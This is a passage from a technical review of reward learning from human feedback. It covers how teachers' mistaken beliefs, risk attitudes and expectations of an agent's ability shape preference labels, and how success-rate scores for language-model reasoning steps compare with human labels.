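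The direct effect made up about two thirds of the total on ice and somewhat under half on grass. This may be because a single answer on a five-point scale is a crude measure of what someone believes, or because people did what they thought the message was meant to make them do. Shaheen and colleagues worded it as a description of the ground to avoid this, but telling people that cliff edges are "dangerous" still strongly suggests what they should do.

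About 97% of the participants were from Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. None of them saw Elfie carry out a plan, so the study can't show whether watching the agent walk safely along an edge would have changed their minds. The messages were also extreme, while a real teacher might be only slightly wrong about the ground.

Within those limits, the study shows that a teacher can favour a longer route while wanting exactly what the reward describes. Values computed from the teacher's belief about the ground would have predicted this feedback much better.

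### Several explanations for the same choice

The teacher may favour the long route because of a mistaken belief, but may also be right. If the true p is 0.03, the long route is better, and the value estimates of an agent that assumes firm ground are wrong. The table gives four explanations for the teacher's preference and what would change the teacher's mind under each.

| Explanation | In the two-route example | What would make the teacher favour the short route |
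|---|---|---|
| Dynamics belief | The teacher thinks p is above 0.019 | Learning that the ground is firmer |
| Risk aversion | The teacher thinks p is 0.01 but gives the possible fall extra weight | A chance of slipping very close to 0 |
| Missing cost | The teacher dislikes each step beside the drop by more than 2 points | A short route that avoids the edge |
| Protecting a learner | The teacher expects random steps over the edge during training | The end of exploration |

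A label of "good" for the long route fits every row, and so do a hundred such labels. The last explanation can even produce the same numbers as the first. If exploration sends the agent over the edge on 2% of its steps beside the drop, its values during training are those for p = 0.02. SARSA, unlike Q-learning, would learn these values. (A teacher who thinks the agent will stay clumsy after training has a capability belief, which the end of exploration would not change.)

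Reward functions often omit relevant penalties because designers tend to reward what is easy to measure. In a navigation task in *CRED* (2026), a study of learning from preferences, the robot was supposed to avoid crossing asphalt roads. If the reward had measured only path length, the detours around those roads would have looked pointless.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) found something similar with passengers. Fifteen people drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles, one of which was secretly their own. Overall, they preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, although the difference was significant in only two of the four driving tasks. They also tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, but were often wrong about which it was.

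The researchers computed no values, so the study doesn't show that passengers preferred an option with a lower return. It suggests that a reward inferred from how people drive would leave out some of what they want as passengers, perhaps because passengers feel less in control.

### Risk aversion and prospect theory

An expected value treats a 2% chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 2. The preference models based on return and regret do the same, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their work leaves risk aversion aside. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choice, instead allows losses to count for more than gains and small probabilities to count for more than their size. In the version that Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) use in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, an outcome R has the subjective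 value

v(R) = R^α for a gain, or −λ × (−R)^β for a loss

and a probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here λ sets how much more losses matter than gains, and α and β shrink differences between large amounts. γ (no longer a discount factor) distorts the probabilities of gains, and δ does the same for losses. Kwon and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported: 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

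A teacher with these parameters who correctly believes that p is 0.01 gives the 0.020 chance of a fall a weight of about 0.067 and treats the fall as a loss of about 132. The short route therefore has a subjective value of about −4.3, compared with 1.8 for the certain 2 from the long route. The teacher prefers the long route even though the short one is worth 3.84 on average. For this person, the preference switches near p = 0.002 instead of 0.019. At p = 0 they would choose the short route, so risk aversion can't explain why a teacher who is sure that the ground is firm still wants the detour.

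Kwon and colleagues tested the theory on people making their own choices rather than judging an agent. Thirty online workers imagined approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late, which carried a smaller fine. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was then the better choice on average. When one option was much better, people chose it in 93% of trials. Departures from expected value seem to matter most when the options are close in value, as the two routes are at p = 0.01.

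In a second task, people built a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people in the online version chose the stable tower. The logistic rule cannot predict a majority for the option with the lower average, so prospect theory fitted these choices much better.

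That success is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the researchers fitted the parameters to the same tower choices. With Tversky and Kahneman's own parameter values, the unstable tower has a subjective value of about 15.7 and the stable one about 14.0, so the theory would have predicted the opposite choice. Its extra parameters let it describe many patterns after the fact.

A smaller study with 17 people was a fairer test. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze game, with values computed from the known maze, and used them to predict the same person's moves in another. Prospect theory predicted the moves significantly better. In the second maze, 12 people tried for a 5% chance of 25 points instead of taking a certain 2, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Fifteen took about 0.9 points instead of a route that paid 1.6 but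 carried a 5% chance of losing 10, although the riskier route was worth more on average. At least ten people must have made both choices. Giving extra weight to small probabilities would explain this, but general caution would not.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, also tested their model on behaviour it had not learned from. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The researchers inferred each person's costs and attitude to risk from one minute of driving and tested the predictions on another minute. Allowing for risk improved predictions of the distance between the cars by up to 22%, and by about 3% for a participant whom the model classed as risk-neutral. The participants evidently differed a great deal, which supports the argument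 in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) that models of human feedback have to be personal.

Singh and colleagues' model also shows why risk aversion and pessimistic beliefs are hard to separate. It uses a broad class of risk measures, each mathematically equivalent to planning for the worst of a set of possible probabilities. A teacher who thinks p could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03 and plans for the worst will make the same choices as one who is sure that p is 0.03. For one cautious driver, the fitted model put the probability that the car in front would brake at between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. Nobody had told the drivers the true figure, so this driver may have been averse to risk, misinformed or both.

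This driver's behaviour is harder to explain by a missing cost. The risk-neutral model's cost weights were fitted separately and came out almost the same as those of the model with risk, yet it predicted the driving much less well. That comparison covers only the costs the researchers included, such as the distance between the cars and sudden changes in acceleration.

### Mistaking fear for a taste

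Suppose the ground is firm, but the teacher believes that p is 0.03 and so favours the long route. An agent that knows the ground is firm, and assumes the teacher knows it too, can explain the preference only by changing the reward. It might conclude that every step earns a reward instead of a penalty of 1, since the long route would then be better. On an open field with no drop, this agent would wander for as long as it could. It might instead conclude that steps beside a drop carry an extra penalty. That is less harmful, but the agent would still detour around a drop with a sturdy railing. The teacher wanted neither behaviour and was only trying to avoid a fall.

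A teacher's false confidence can be worse. Suppose p is really 0.1, which makes the short route worth about −14.6, but the teacher thinks the ground is firm and approves of that route. If the agent knows the true p and the other rewards, it can explain this approval only by inferring that the penalty for a fall is less than about 13 points, instead of 100. It would then take risks elsewhere that would horrify the teacher.

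A small error in a belief about p can do more damage than a larger one. Believing that p is 0.015 when it is 0 leaves the order of the routes unchanged, but believing that it is 0.02 when it is 0.018 reverses the order. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations where demonstrators underestimated the chance of unintended moves. The error in the inferred reward was more closely related to how much the demonstrators' behaviour changed than to how wrong their beliefs were.

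Misreading a teacher's risk aversion has a similar effect. Tung and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, using only simulated teachers. When the teacher followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed the teacher used expected values made worse choices than one that allowed for prospect theory. When the teacher did use expected values, the simpler learner did better, because the other had more parameters to estimate from the same data.

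### Inferring the reward and the belief together

One remedy is to model the teacher's expectations separately from the reward. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the same kind of score as SP3O, a clip's rewards plus the return V that the teacher expects afterwards, but allows V to be wrong. In its example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and the teacher falsely believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. The teacher therefore approves of a step to the left. A learner that knows the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes that choices follow regret infers a large reward at the left edge. A learner that fits the reward and V separately can instead attribute the approval to the teacher's mistaken V.

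Marklund and Van Roy prove that the reward recovered this way represents the teacher's goals, provided that such a reward exists and that the teacher imagines what follows each clip in a consistent way when judging it. The method protects against mistaken beliefs about what happens after a clip, but not against every objection a fearful teacher might have. If two clips show complete routes and the agent happens not to slip, the short one scores 6 and the long one 2. A teacher who still prefers the long route because the agent could have fallen is judging the decision rather than the outcome. The score can include that judgement only as an extra penalty in the reward.

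Another approach is to infer what the teacher believes about the environment's dynamics. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first learned a simulated user's belief from behaviour with a known goal, then used that belief to interpret demonstrations with an unknown goal. The paper reports that this method inferred rewards accurately, whereas standard inference, which assumed that the user understood the real dynamics, failed.

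Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer the reward and the belief at the same time, from ratings. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. Their method, GeReL, assumes that the teacher works out what the robot ought to do, given the reward the teacher has in mind and what they believe about the robot, and rates actual behaviour by how well it matches. For n actions, the expected rating is

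highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

where π is the policy the teacher expects, with some randomness allowed. The program searches for the combinations of reward and belief that best explain the ratings, starting from prior assumptions about both.

On a 7-by-7 grid, Gong and Zhang first simulated teachers who believed, for instance, that the "up" and "down" actions were reversed. GeReL's error in the learned reward was 12.2, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the teacher's belief was correct. That version learned roughly the opposite of what the teacher wanted.

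They then asked people to rate a robot that fetched coffee. An umbrella kept the robot dry in the rain but could make it spill the drink. Some people saw a humanoid robot and others a wheeled one (12 valid responses each). Those who saw the humanoid thought it more likely to spill, although the researchers had set it up to spill less. They also said they cared more about it getting wet. GeReL recovered this difference in concern from the ratings, while the version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The groups were small, but this is evidence from people that ignoring a false belief can reverse an inferred preference.

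Joint inference cannot always find a unique answer, as Gong and Zhang acknowledge. In the two-route example, a teacher who believes p is 0.03 values the short route at −0.41. A teacher who knows the ground is firm but dislikes each step beside the drop by 3.2 points values it at −0.4. Under GeReL's formula, with a temperature of 1, both would give the long route about 99% of the highest rating and the short one about 54%. However many ratings they gave on this map, the program could not tell them apart and would have to rely on its prior assumptions.

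Asking different questions would help more than collecting additional ratings. If the penalty for a fall dropped from 100 to 1, the teacher who fears slipping should switch to the short route, while the one who dislikes the edge should not. Asking people directly how likely a slip is, as Shaheen and colleagues did, also gives the program evidence of their belief, independent of the reward.

Once the agent has found that the teacher holds a false belief, it can tell the teacher, or it can act as the teacher expects when doing so is only slightly worse. Letting the teacher watch the agent cross safely might also help, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a fearful teacher may never let it try.

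## Teachers' beliefs about what the agent can do

A teacher can be certain the ground is firm and still want the agent to keep away from the drop, because they expect the agent to make mistakes. Suppose the agent has a chance q, on each of the two steps beside the drop, of choosing the wrong direction and walking over the edge. The arithmetic is the same as for slipping, so the long route is better once q passes about 0.019.

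The regret model can't describe this teacher, because the best possible policy never walks over the edge when the ground is firm. Q\* is therefore still 6 for the short route and 2 for the long one, however clumsy the agent is. If the teacher had instead believed that the ground was slippery, Q\* would have changed.

### Advantage under an imagined policy

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that teachers judge an action by its advantage under the policy they imagine the agent will follow. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) If B is the imagined policy, the score of a clip is the sum of

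A_B(s,a) = Q_B(s,a) − V_B(s)

over its steps. As with regret, the logistic rule then turns the difference between two clips' scores into a probability. (The examples below use a temperature of 1.)

If the teacher imagines a perfect agent, A_B is the optimal advantage and this model is the same as the regret model. COACH also equates feedback with an advantage, but it uses the agent's actual policy at that moment. B is the teacher's belief about the agent, and it may describe an agent that has not finished training.

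The paper illustrates the idea with a small decision problem. The agent can take a safe action or a risky one, and after the risky one it must act again and may blunder. Suppose the reward is 0 for the safe action, 1 for the risky action with the right follow-up, and −1 for the risky action with a blunder. A teacher who expects a blunder with probability q values the risky action at (1 − q) − q, or 1 − 2q, which is worse than the safe action when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.8 the risky action is worth −0.6, and the model gives a probability of 0.65 that the teacher prefers the safe action. The regret model gives 0.27 because it values the risky action at 1, the reward a perfect agent would get.

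In the two-route example, the prediction also depends on where a clip stops. Suppose a teacher believes that q is 0.03 and watches the agent begin each route without a mistake. The rewards so far are equal, so the routes differ only in the value the teacher expects from the rest of the walk.

| Steps shown | Expected from the rest, short route | Expected from the rest, long route | Probability that the teacher prefers the short route |
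|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4.73 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.98 |

The teacher prefers the long route after the agent's first step, when both dangerous steps are still ahead, but prefers the short route after the third, when the danger is over, as the regret model predicts. Each safe step beside the drop counts in the agent's favour because it is better than what this teacher expected on average. A designer who ends clips just before the difficult part will therefore collect more cautious answers than one who shows whole successful walks, even from the same people.

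### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also ask which belief a teacher ought to have. Their ideal belief describes the agent as it will be after training, at its best. They prove that a teacher with a different belief costs the agent at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in return, where γ is the discount factor and δ measures the mismatch between the two beliefs. For the proof, let δ be the largest error that the teacher's belief causes in the gap between the values of two actions in the same state. (If each value can be wrong by up to ε, a gap can be wrong by up to 2ε.)

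The proof assumes that teachers compare single actions and never answer at random, so they always choose the action with the higher A_B. Because V_B is the same for both actions, this is also the action with the higher Q_B. The proof further assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate choice for every state, so the agent can follow the teacher's choice in each state without changing what it does in any other.

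Now take any state. Let b be the action the teacher favours and a the action that the ideal policy would take. The teacher values b at least as highly as a. Since the teacher's view of the gap is wrong by at most δ, the true value of a can exceed that of b by at most δ. If the agent takes b once and then follows the ideal policy, it loses at most δ. If it follows the teacher's choices for two steps, it loses at most δ + γδ, because the second loss arrives one step later. If it follows them forever, the loss is at most

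δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ)

The last assumption is that the values under the ideal belief can stand in for those of the best policy that training could produce. Any error in that substitution would add to the loss.

With γ at 0.9 the bound is 10δ, and with γ at 0.99 it is 100δ. It is this large because it allows for a mistake of size δ at every step. In the two-route example only the first step is in dispute, so the agent can lose at most δ. Suppose the trained agent will never blunder, but the teacher thinks q will be 0.03. The short route is really better by 4 points, but the teacher thinks the long one is better by 2.41. δ is therefore 6.41, and the agent loses 4 points. If the teacher thought q would be 0.01, δ would be 2.16, but the agent would lose nothing because the teacher would still pick the short route.

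The assumption about noise is the least worrying, since repeated answers from a noisy teacher still reveal which action they favour. Dandekar and colleagues also give bounds for noisy preferences in the version published in 2026. The assumption of a tabular policy is harder to accept. Such a policy can store any action for any state, so it doesn't limit the agent, and any clumsiness has to come from something else, such as errors in carrying out the chosen action. A neural network is limited in a different way, because correcting its behaviour in one state changes its behaviour in others.

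### Wrong beliefs in a gridworld

Dandekar and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong belief does, using simulated teachers on a 7-by-7 grid. They gave the agent a level of action noise, the chance that it does something other than the action it chose. They then varied the noise level the teacher believed the agent had, and calculated the teacher's preferences from that belief.

When the actual noise level was 0, 0.3 or 0.5, the agent did best with a teacher who believed the correct level. At 0.1, it did best with a teacher who assumed the agent was perfect, scoring 3.11, compared with 1.47 when the teacher's belief was correct.

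The theory rules out this exception. A teacher with the ideal belief has a δ of 0, so under the assumptions of the proof no other belief could lead to a better policy. Either the experiment departed from those assumptions, for instance because the agent had to learn from a limited number of preferences, or a belief that matches the noise is not quite the ideal belief, or the difference arose by chance. The experiment supports telling teachers that an agent makes errors if it does so on a third or half of its moves, but gives no reason to correct a teacher who believes a slightly unreliable agent is perfect.

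The simulated teachers followed the belief-based model by design, so this experiment also can't show whether people's preferences depend on what they think an agent can do.

### Driving clips and what people expect of the car

Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people for a study of preferences about driving. They primed one group to think of the driving agent as safe and another to think of it as unsafe, and compared both with a control group. If the theory is right, people who expect the agent to drive badly should be more likely to favour the cautious option.

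The two primed groups differed significantly in their preferences (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance that they score lower. Without ties, the odds that the first person scores higher are nearly two to one, a moderate effect for a brief intervention.

The analysis covered 46 people per group, leaving out a large share of those recruited, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Neither primed group differed significantly from the control group. That could be because the groups were small, since a shift half the size of the difference between the primed groups would be hard to detect with 46 people in each. But the result is a difference between groups given opposite messages, so a designer can't infer from it that telling teachers the truth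 about a mediocre agent would noticeably change what they approve of.

A difference between groups also wouldn't show that the formula is right, because someone who has just heard that a car is unsafe may become more careful in general, without working out what the car will do after the clip ends. A study could separate these explanations by varying where the clips stop. General caution should affect judgments of a clip that ends after the danger about as much as judgments of one that ends before it, whereas the belief-based model predicts a large difference.

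### When caution pays

Under the belief-based model, a teacher should prefer the cautious route if the trained agent will blunder often enough to make that route better. The harm from misjudging how often the agent will blunder depends on whether the teacher's estimate is too high or too low.

| Real chance of a blunder at each step beside the drop | Value of the short route | Lost if the teacher insists on the long route | Lost if the teacher insists on the short route |
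|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.84 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.41 |
| 0.1 | −14.61 | 0 | 16.61 |

Taking the long route unnecessarily loses at most 4 points here, while taking the short route with an error-prone agent can lose over 100. A teacher who is unsure of the agent's ability should therefore lean towards the long route. If they think the agent will either make no mistakes or blunder on 10% of the steps beside the drop, the short route is better on average only when the second case has less than about a 19% chance. If the penalty for falling were 1 instead of 100, the long route would be better only when the agent blunders on more than about 24% of those steps.

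The best route to teach depends on how able the agent will be when it uses what it has learned. An agent that makes mistakes on 3% of these steps today, but will make them on only 1% after training, should learn the short route. A teacher who sees today's mistakes will probably approve of the long route instead. Those labels stay in the training data and count against the short route long after the agent has improved.

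Caution during training is reasonable if a fall would destroy the robot. But a designer can handle that risk with a railing or a simulator, and use the teacher's preferences only to decide what the finished agent should do.

In simulations from *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), teachers did worse when they overlooked a learner's restrictions and when they assumed more restrictions than the learner had. The teachers gave demonstrations instead of approval and knew the whole task, including its rewards. In one example, a learner on a grid collects stars worth 1 and plus signs worth 0.9, but has a rule against going near green objects. Without that rule, the best policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. If the rule forbids this, a learner shown that policy copies it as closely as it can and earns less reward than it could have. A teacher who knows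 about the rule demonstrates the best policy the learner can follow. If the teacher has the rule right, this is never worse than ignoring the rule, because the teacher could always demonstrate what the learner would have ended up doing anyway.

### Telling teachers about the learner's limits

The simplest remedy is to tell teachers what the agent can and can't do. Some of the best evidence that this works again comes from demonstrations. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) began with a simulation in which every demonstration completed its task. When the path, grip angle or timing varied from one demonstration to the next, the robot's success rate fell by an average of 70 percentage points. People can cope with that variety, but this robot couldn't when learning from 30 demonstrations.

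Sun and colleagues then trained ten novices with a headset that displayed a corridor for the robot's path, the right contact angle and a speed bar. Another ten practised for as long without these cues. Everyone then gave new demonstrations without guidance. Robots that learned from the trained group had a success rate at handling blocks that was 63 percentage points higher on average. Two months later, without a refresher, the trained group still had a 39-point advantage with unfamiliar fruit. The groups were small, and the cues showed people how to move, not what to expect of the robot. Still, the results show that novices can learn to teach within a particular learner's limits and retain the skill.

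If a short message about an agent's ability changes which behaviour people prefer, a developer who trains an agent on approval could abuse this by choosing the message that produces the most convenient preferences. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish such manipulation from honest calibration, which brings teachers' beliefs closer to the agent's real ability. Telling teachers how often the agent has been measured to blunder would be calibration, while telling them it is an expert just to get bolder behaviour would be manipulation.

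### Letting teachers watch the agent

Teachers can also judge an agent's ability by watching it. In a study by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, people who trained an improving dog judged its ability well, but they could see its behaviour change. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and concluded that teachers judge learning by visible cues, which can mislead them. In some of the studies, the robot learned nothing during the session, but scripted gaze and responsive movements made it look attentive, and people adjusted or exaggerated their demonstrations to help it. Teachers can also miss real learning, since a robot may update its model constantly without any change that they could notice.

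A designer can check what teachers have learned from watching an agent by asking them to predict what it will do next. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants first see a robot act in sample environments, then predict its path in a new one. The samples show, for example, how much longer a path the robot will take to avoid mud. A designer could give the same test before a feedback session to find out which teachers have accurate expectations of the agent. The test would only measure beliefs about the agent's present policy, though, and teachers would still have to judge how far training will improve it.

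Watching also helps little if the teacher misreads what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a theoretical paper, deals with beliefs about what an agent has already done rather than what it will be able to do. A teacher might praise a robot for grasping a ball when it has only moved its hand in front of the ball. An algorithm with access to the teacher's belief can assign the feedback to the grasp the teacher imagined. The belief-based preference model assumes that the teacher has seen the clip correctly and can be wrong only about what comes next.

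Explaining what a robot is uncertain about can help teachers more than showing them its behaviour. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns to carry a cup across a table from demonstrations in which its distance from a laptop varies a lot. The variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, or that they were busy keeping the cup upright. Their program looks for such features, reports the robot's uncertainty about how to handle them and requests new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after watching the robot act or receiving no guidance, though some misread the prompt.

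### Learners that report what they have understood

Two recent experiments give the learner a model of what the teacher thinks the learner knows. When this differs from what it has learned, the learner displays a statement to correct the teacher.

*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses a card-sorting task. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and a hidden rule sorts the cards by one of these. If the rule is that red cards go in the first bin and blue cards in the second, green cards can go in either. People who teach this rule tend to keep sorting red and blue cards, which feels relevant but may never rule out that the bins depend on shape. The program tracks this habit, and when it detects a false belief, it displays a message such as "you seem to want me to know that the rule is about colour, but it could still be about fill".

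Thirty people each taught the new learner and two simpler ones, which could only report how confident they were about some part of the rule. The researchers also let the simpler learners make two statements at a time, so that any advantage for the new learner would not come merely from giving more information. They scored each card by how much it could teach the learner, as a share of what the best available card could have taught. After two-statement messages, people chose significantly more informative cards for the new learner than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful. They did not finish faster with it, and they were no more confident that they understood what it knew. Many said they could hardly tell the three learners apart.

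Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, apply the idea to preferences. Usually a program chooses two behaviours and asks which is better. Since it doesn't know the answer in advance, the best it can expect is to halve the remaining possibilities, which is one bit of information. A teacher who knows the goal can instead build a pair that rules out three quarters of them, or two bits. To find such a pair, the teacher needs to know which possibilities the learner has already eliminated. If another teacher has covered the same ground in the meantime, the new pair may add nothing. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that, when answers contain no noise,

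bits gained ≥ bits the teacher expects − bits the teacher has missed

In simulations, learners that chose their own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per reward feature to reach a set level of accuracy, while learners with fully informed teachers needed 0.8. When four teachers took turns without knowing what the others had taught, learners needed about 1.1 rounds per feature. Statements that targeted the current teacher's false beliefs lowered this to about 0.95. Statements that only summarised what the learner believed stopped helping once there were 20 or more features.

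The researchers then asked 101 people to teach a program where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see. Before each of the person's turns, the program could show a pair of arrangements and mark the one it had learned to prefer. Targeted statements led to a more accurate final reward than no statements (a standardised difference of 0.30) or summaries (0.24), but both effects were small. Part of that gain may have come from the second teacher's rounds. In the rounds taught by people, targeted statements reduced the program's regret more than no statements did, but not significantly more than summaries did.

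Both experiments corrected teachers' beliefs about what the learner knew of the task, and neither learner had trouble acting on what it had learned. A robot beside a drop may know exactly where the path runs and still misstep. To correct a teacher's belief about what it can do, the robot would have to report something like its rate of missteps near an edge. The teacher could choose between the two routes from that rate alone, since the route to approve changes at about 2%.

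## Value estimates and human judgements of steps in language-model agents

A language model that solves a maths problem in writing, or operates a computer, also acts in steps. The state is the task plus everything the model has written or done so far, and each new line of working or click is an action. If the return is 1 for a successful finish and 0 otherwise, the value of a state is the probability that the model will succeed from there. A teacher can mark whether the same step is correct, or whether it makes progress.

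Researchers use the name "process reward model" for two kinds of program that score individual steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) predicts whether each step is correct, and notes that other work predicts whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model is an approval model if it learns from teachers' labels and a value estimate if it predicts eventual success.

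### Scoring a step by what happens next

Values are cheaper to collect than human labels. A program has a language model continue from a given step several times and checks the final answers. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the usual formula:

value of the step = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

Some researchers train directly on the share of continuations from a step that succeed. Others turn this share into a yes-or-no label, counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

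A problem from Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, shows how these scores can go wrong. The task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. Since 10,101 = 3 × 7 × 13 × 37, the answer is 40. One solution correctly finds that 10,101 = 3 × 3,367 and that 3,367 = 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime. Suppose two models each continue eight times from the last correct step and eight times from the mistake. (The counts are invented.)

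| Step | Teacher's label | Successes, model that checks its work | Successes, model that rarely checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,367 = 7 × 481 | Correct | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 481 is prime | Wrong | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The false step has a value of 0.75 for the first model, because that model usually goes on to factor 481 as 13 × 37. The true step has a value of 0.125 for the second model, because that model nearly always makes the mistake on the next line.

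The yes-or-no rule accepts both steps if the first model writes the continuations. With the second model, it judges both steps correctly here, but only by luck. If each continuation from the correct step has a one-in-eight chance of success, all eight will fail about 34% of the time, and the rule will then reject that step.

The change in value is more informative. At the mistake, the value falls by 0.25 for the first model and by 0.125 for the second. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes process advantage verifiers, which score each step partly by this kind of change, measured with a separate reference model.

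Using a better model for the continuations would not solve the problem. A perfect solver would repair any mistake, so if only the final answer earns reward, every step, including a wrong one, would have an optimal value of 1 and a regret of 0. The teacher still marks the step wrong because 481 isn't prime.

The two kinds of score also differ after a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels partial solutions instead of single steps, because later steps inherit an error, which leaves their own correctness ill-defined. Under its definition, a solution that contains an error stays wrong from that point on, whereas a value estimate can rise again as soon as the model corrects itself.

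### How well success rates match human labels

Xie and colleagues compared value estimates with human judgements on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 solution steps that people labelled for OpenAI. They generated yes-or-no labels from the continuations of seven models, and these agreed with the human labels on 61% to 67% of steps. Model size made little difference. Agreement was 61%, 61% and 63% for general-purpose models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

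The researchers then had another language model read the successful continuations and discard any that succeeded only by correcting the step being judged. Agreement rose, but never above 71%. Later corrections therefore explain only part of the disagreement. The rest probably includes corrections that the second model missed and sound steps from which every continuation failed.

Both errors can carry over to a process reward model trained on such labels. Xie and colleagues trained one that scored the false claim that 481 is prime at 89 out of 100. In another problem, it scored a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 at only 40. They chose these two cases as illustrations, but their wider tests also suggest that the errors carry over.

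Those tests used ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Experts marked the errors, so the score measures agreement with their judgements. The score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. A model that never reports an error gets 0. Discarding the recoveries before training raised the score from 30.4 to 44.3.

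Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, had already found a similar gap in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained process reward models on labels from three sources, tested each model on ProcessBench, and used each to pick the best of eight solutions to a problem.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers when picking from eight |
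|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same problems and solutions, so the labels account for the difference between them. The comparison with human labels is less controlled because PRM800K contains different solutions. Still, training on human labels gave the best results at finding errors, despite using less than a third as much data.

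The gap depended on the difficulty of the problems. On GSM8K, the easiest of the four problem sets, the model trained on success rates scored 74.0 and the model trained on human labels scored 68.2. On the much harder Omni-MATH, they scored 19.8 and 44.3 respectively. The model trained on success rates also accepted 91% of the flawless solutions on GSM8K as correct, but only 41% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, where the model trained on human labels accepted 87%. One would expect this pattern if sound steps get low values on problems that the continuing model usually fails.

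Another weakness was in detecting mistakes that don't change the final answer. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of labels based on success rates, located the error in 1.2% of them. The model trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

Solutions of this kind also help explain why the order in the last column is reversed. When a scorer picks from eight solutions, only the final answer counts, so overlooking flawed working doesn't lower its result. The problem may grow as models get better at checking their own work. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that wrong steps are more often mistaken for correct ones when a model reflects on its work and fixes it.

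Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying them gives a reasonable score for the solution. A value already covers everything that comes later, so multiplying values counts the same risks repeatedly. For models trained on success rates, the score of the last step alone worked better. (Adding up the values of the two routes went wrong for much the same reason.)

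To fix this, they kept only the solutions for which success rates and a language model's judgement pointed to the same step as the first error. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well as training on the language model's judgements of the full set. With more data, their final models scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench.

### Running both scores on the same solution

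In *DuaShepherd*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) built something close to the pairing of H and Q in TAMER+RL. From the same base model, they trained one model on PRM800K to predict correctness and another on Math-Shepherd to predict eventual success.

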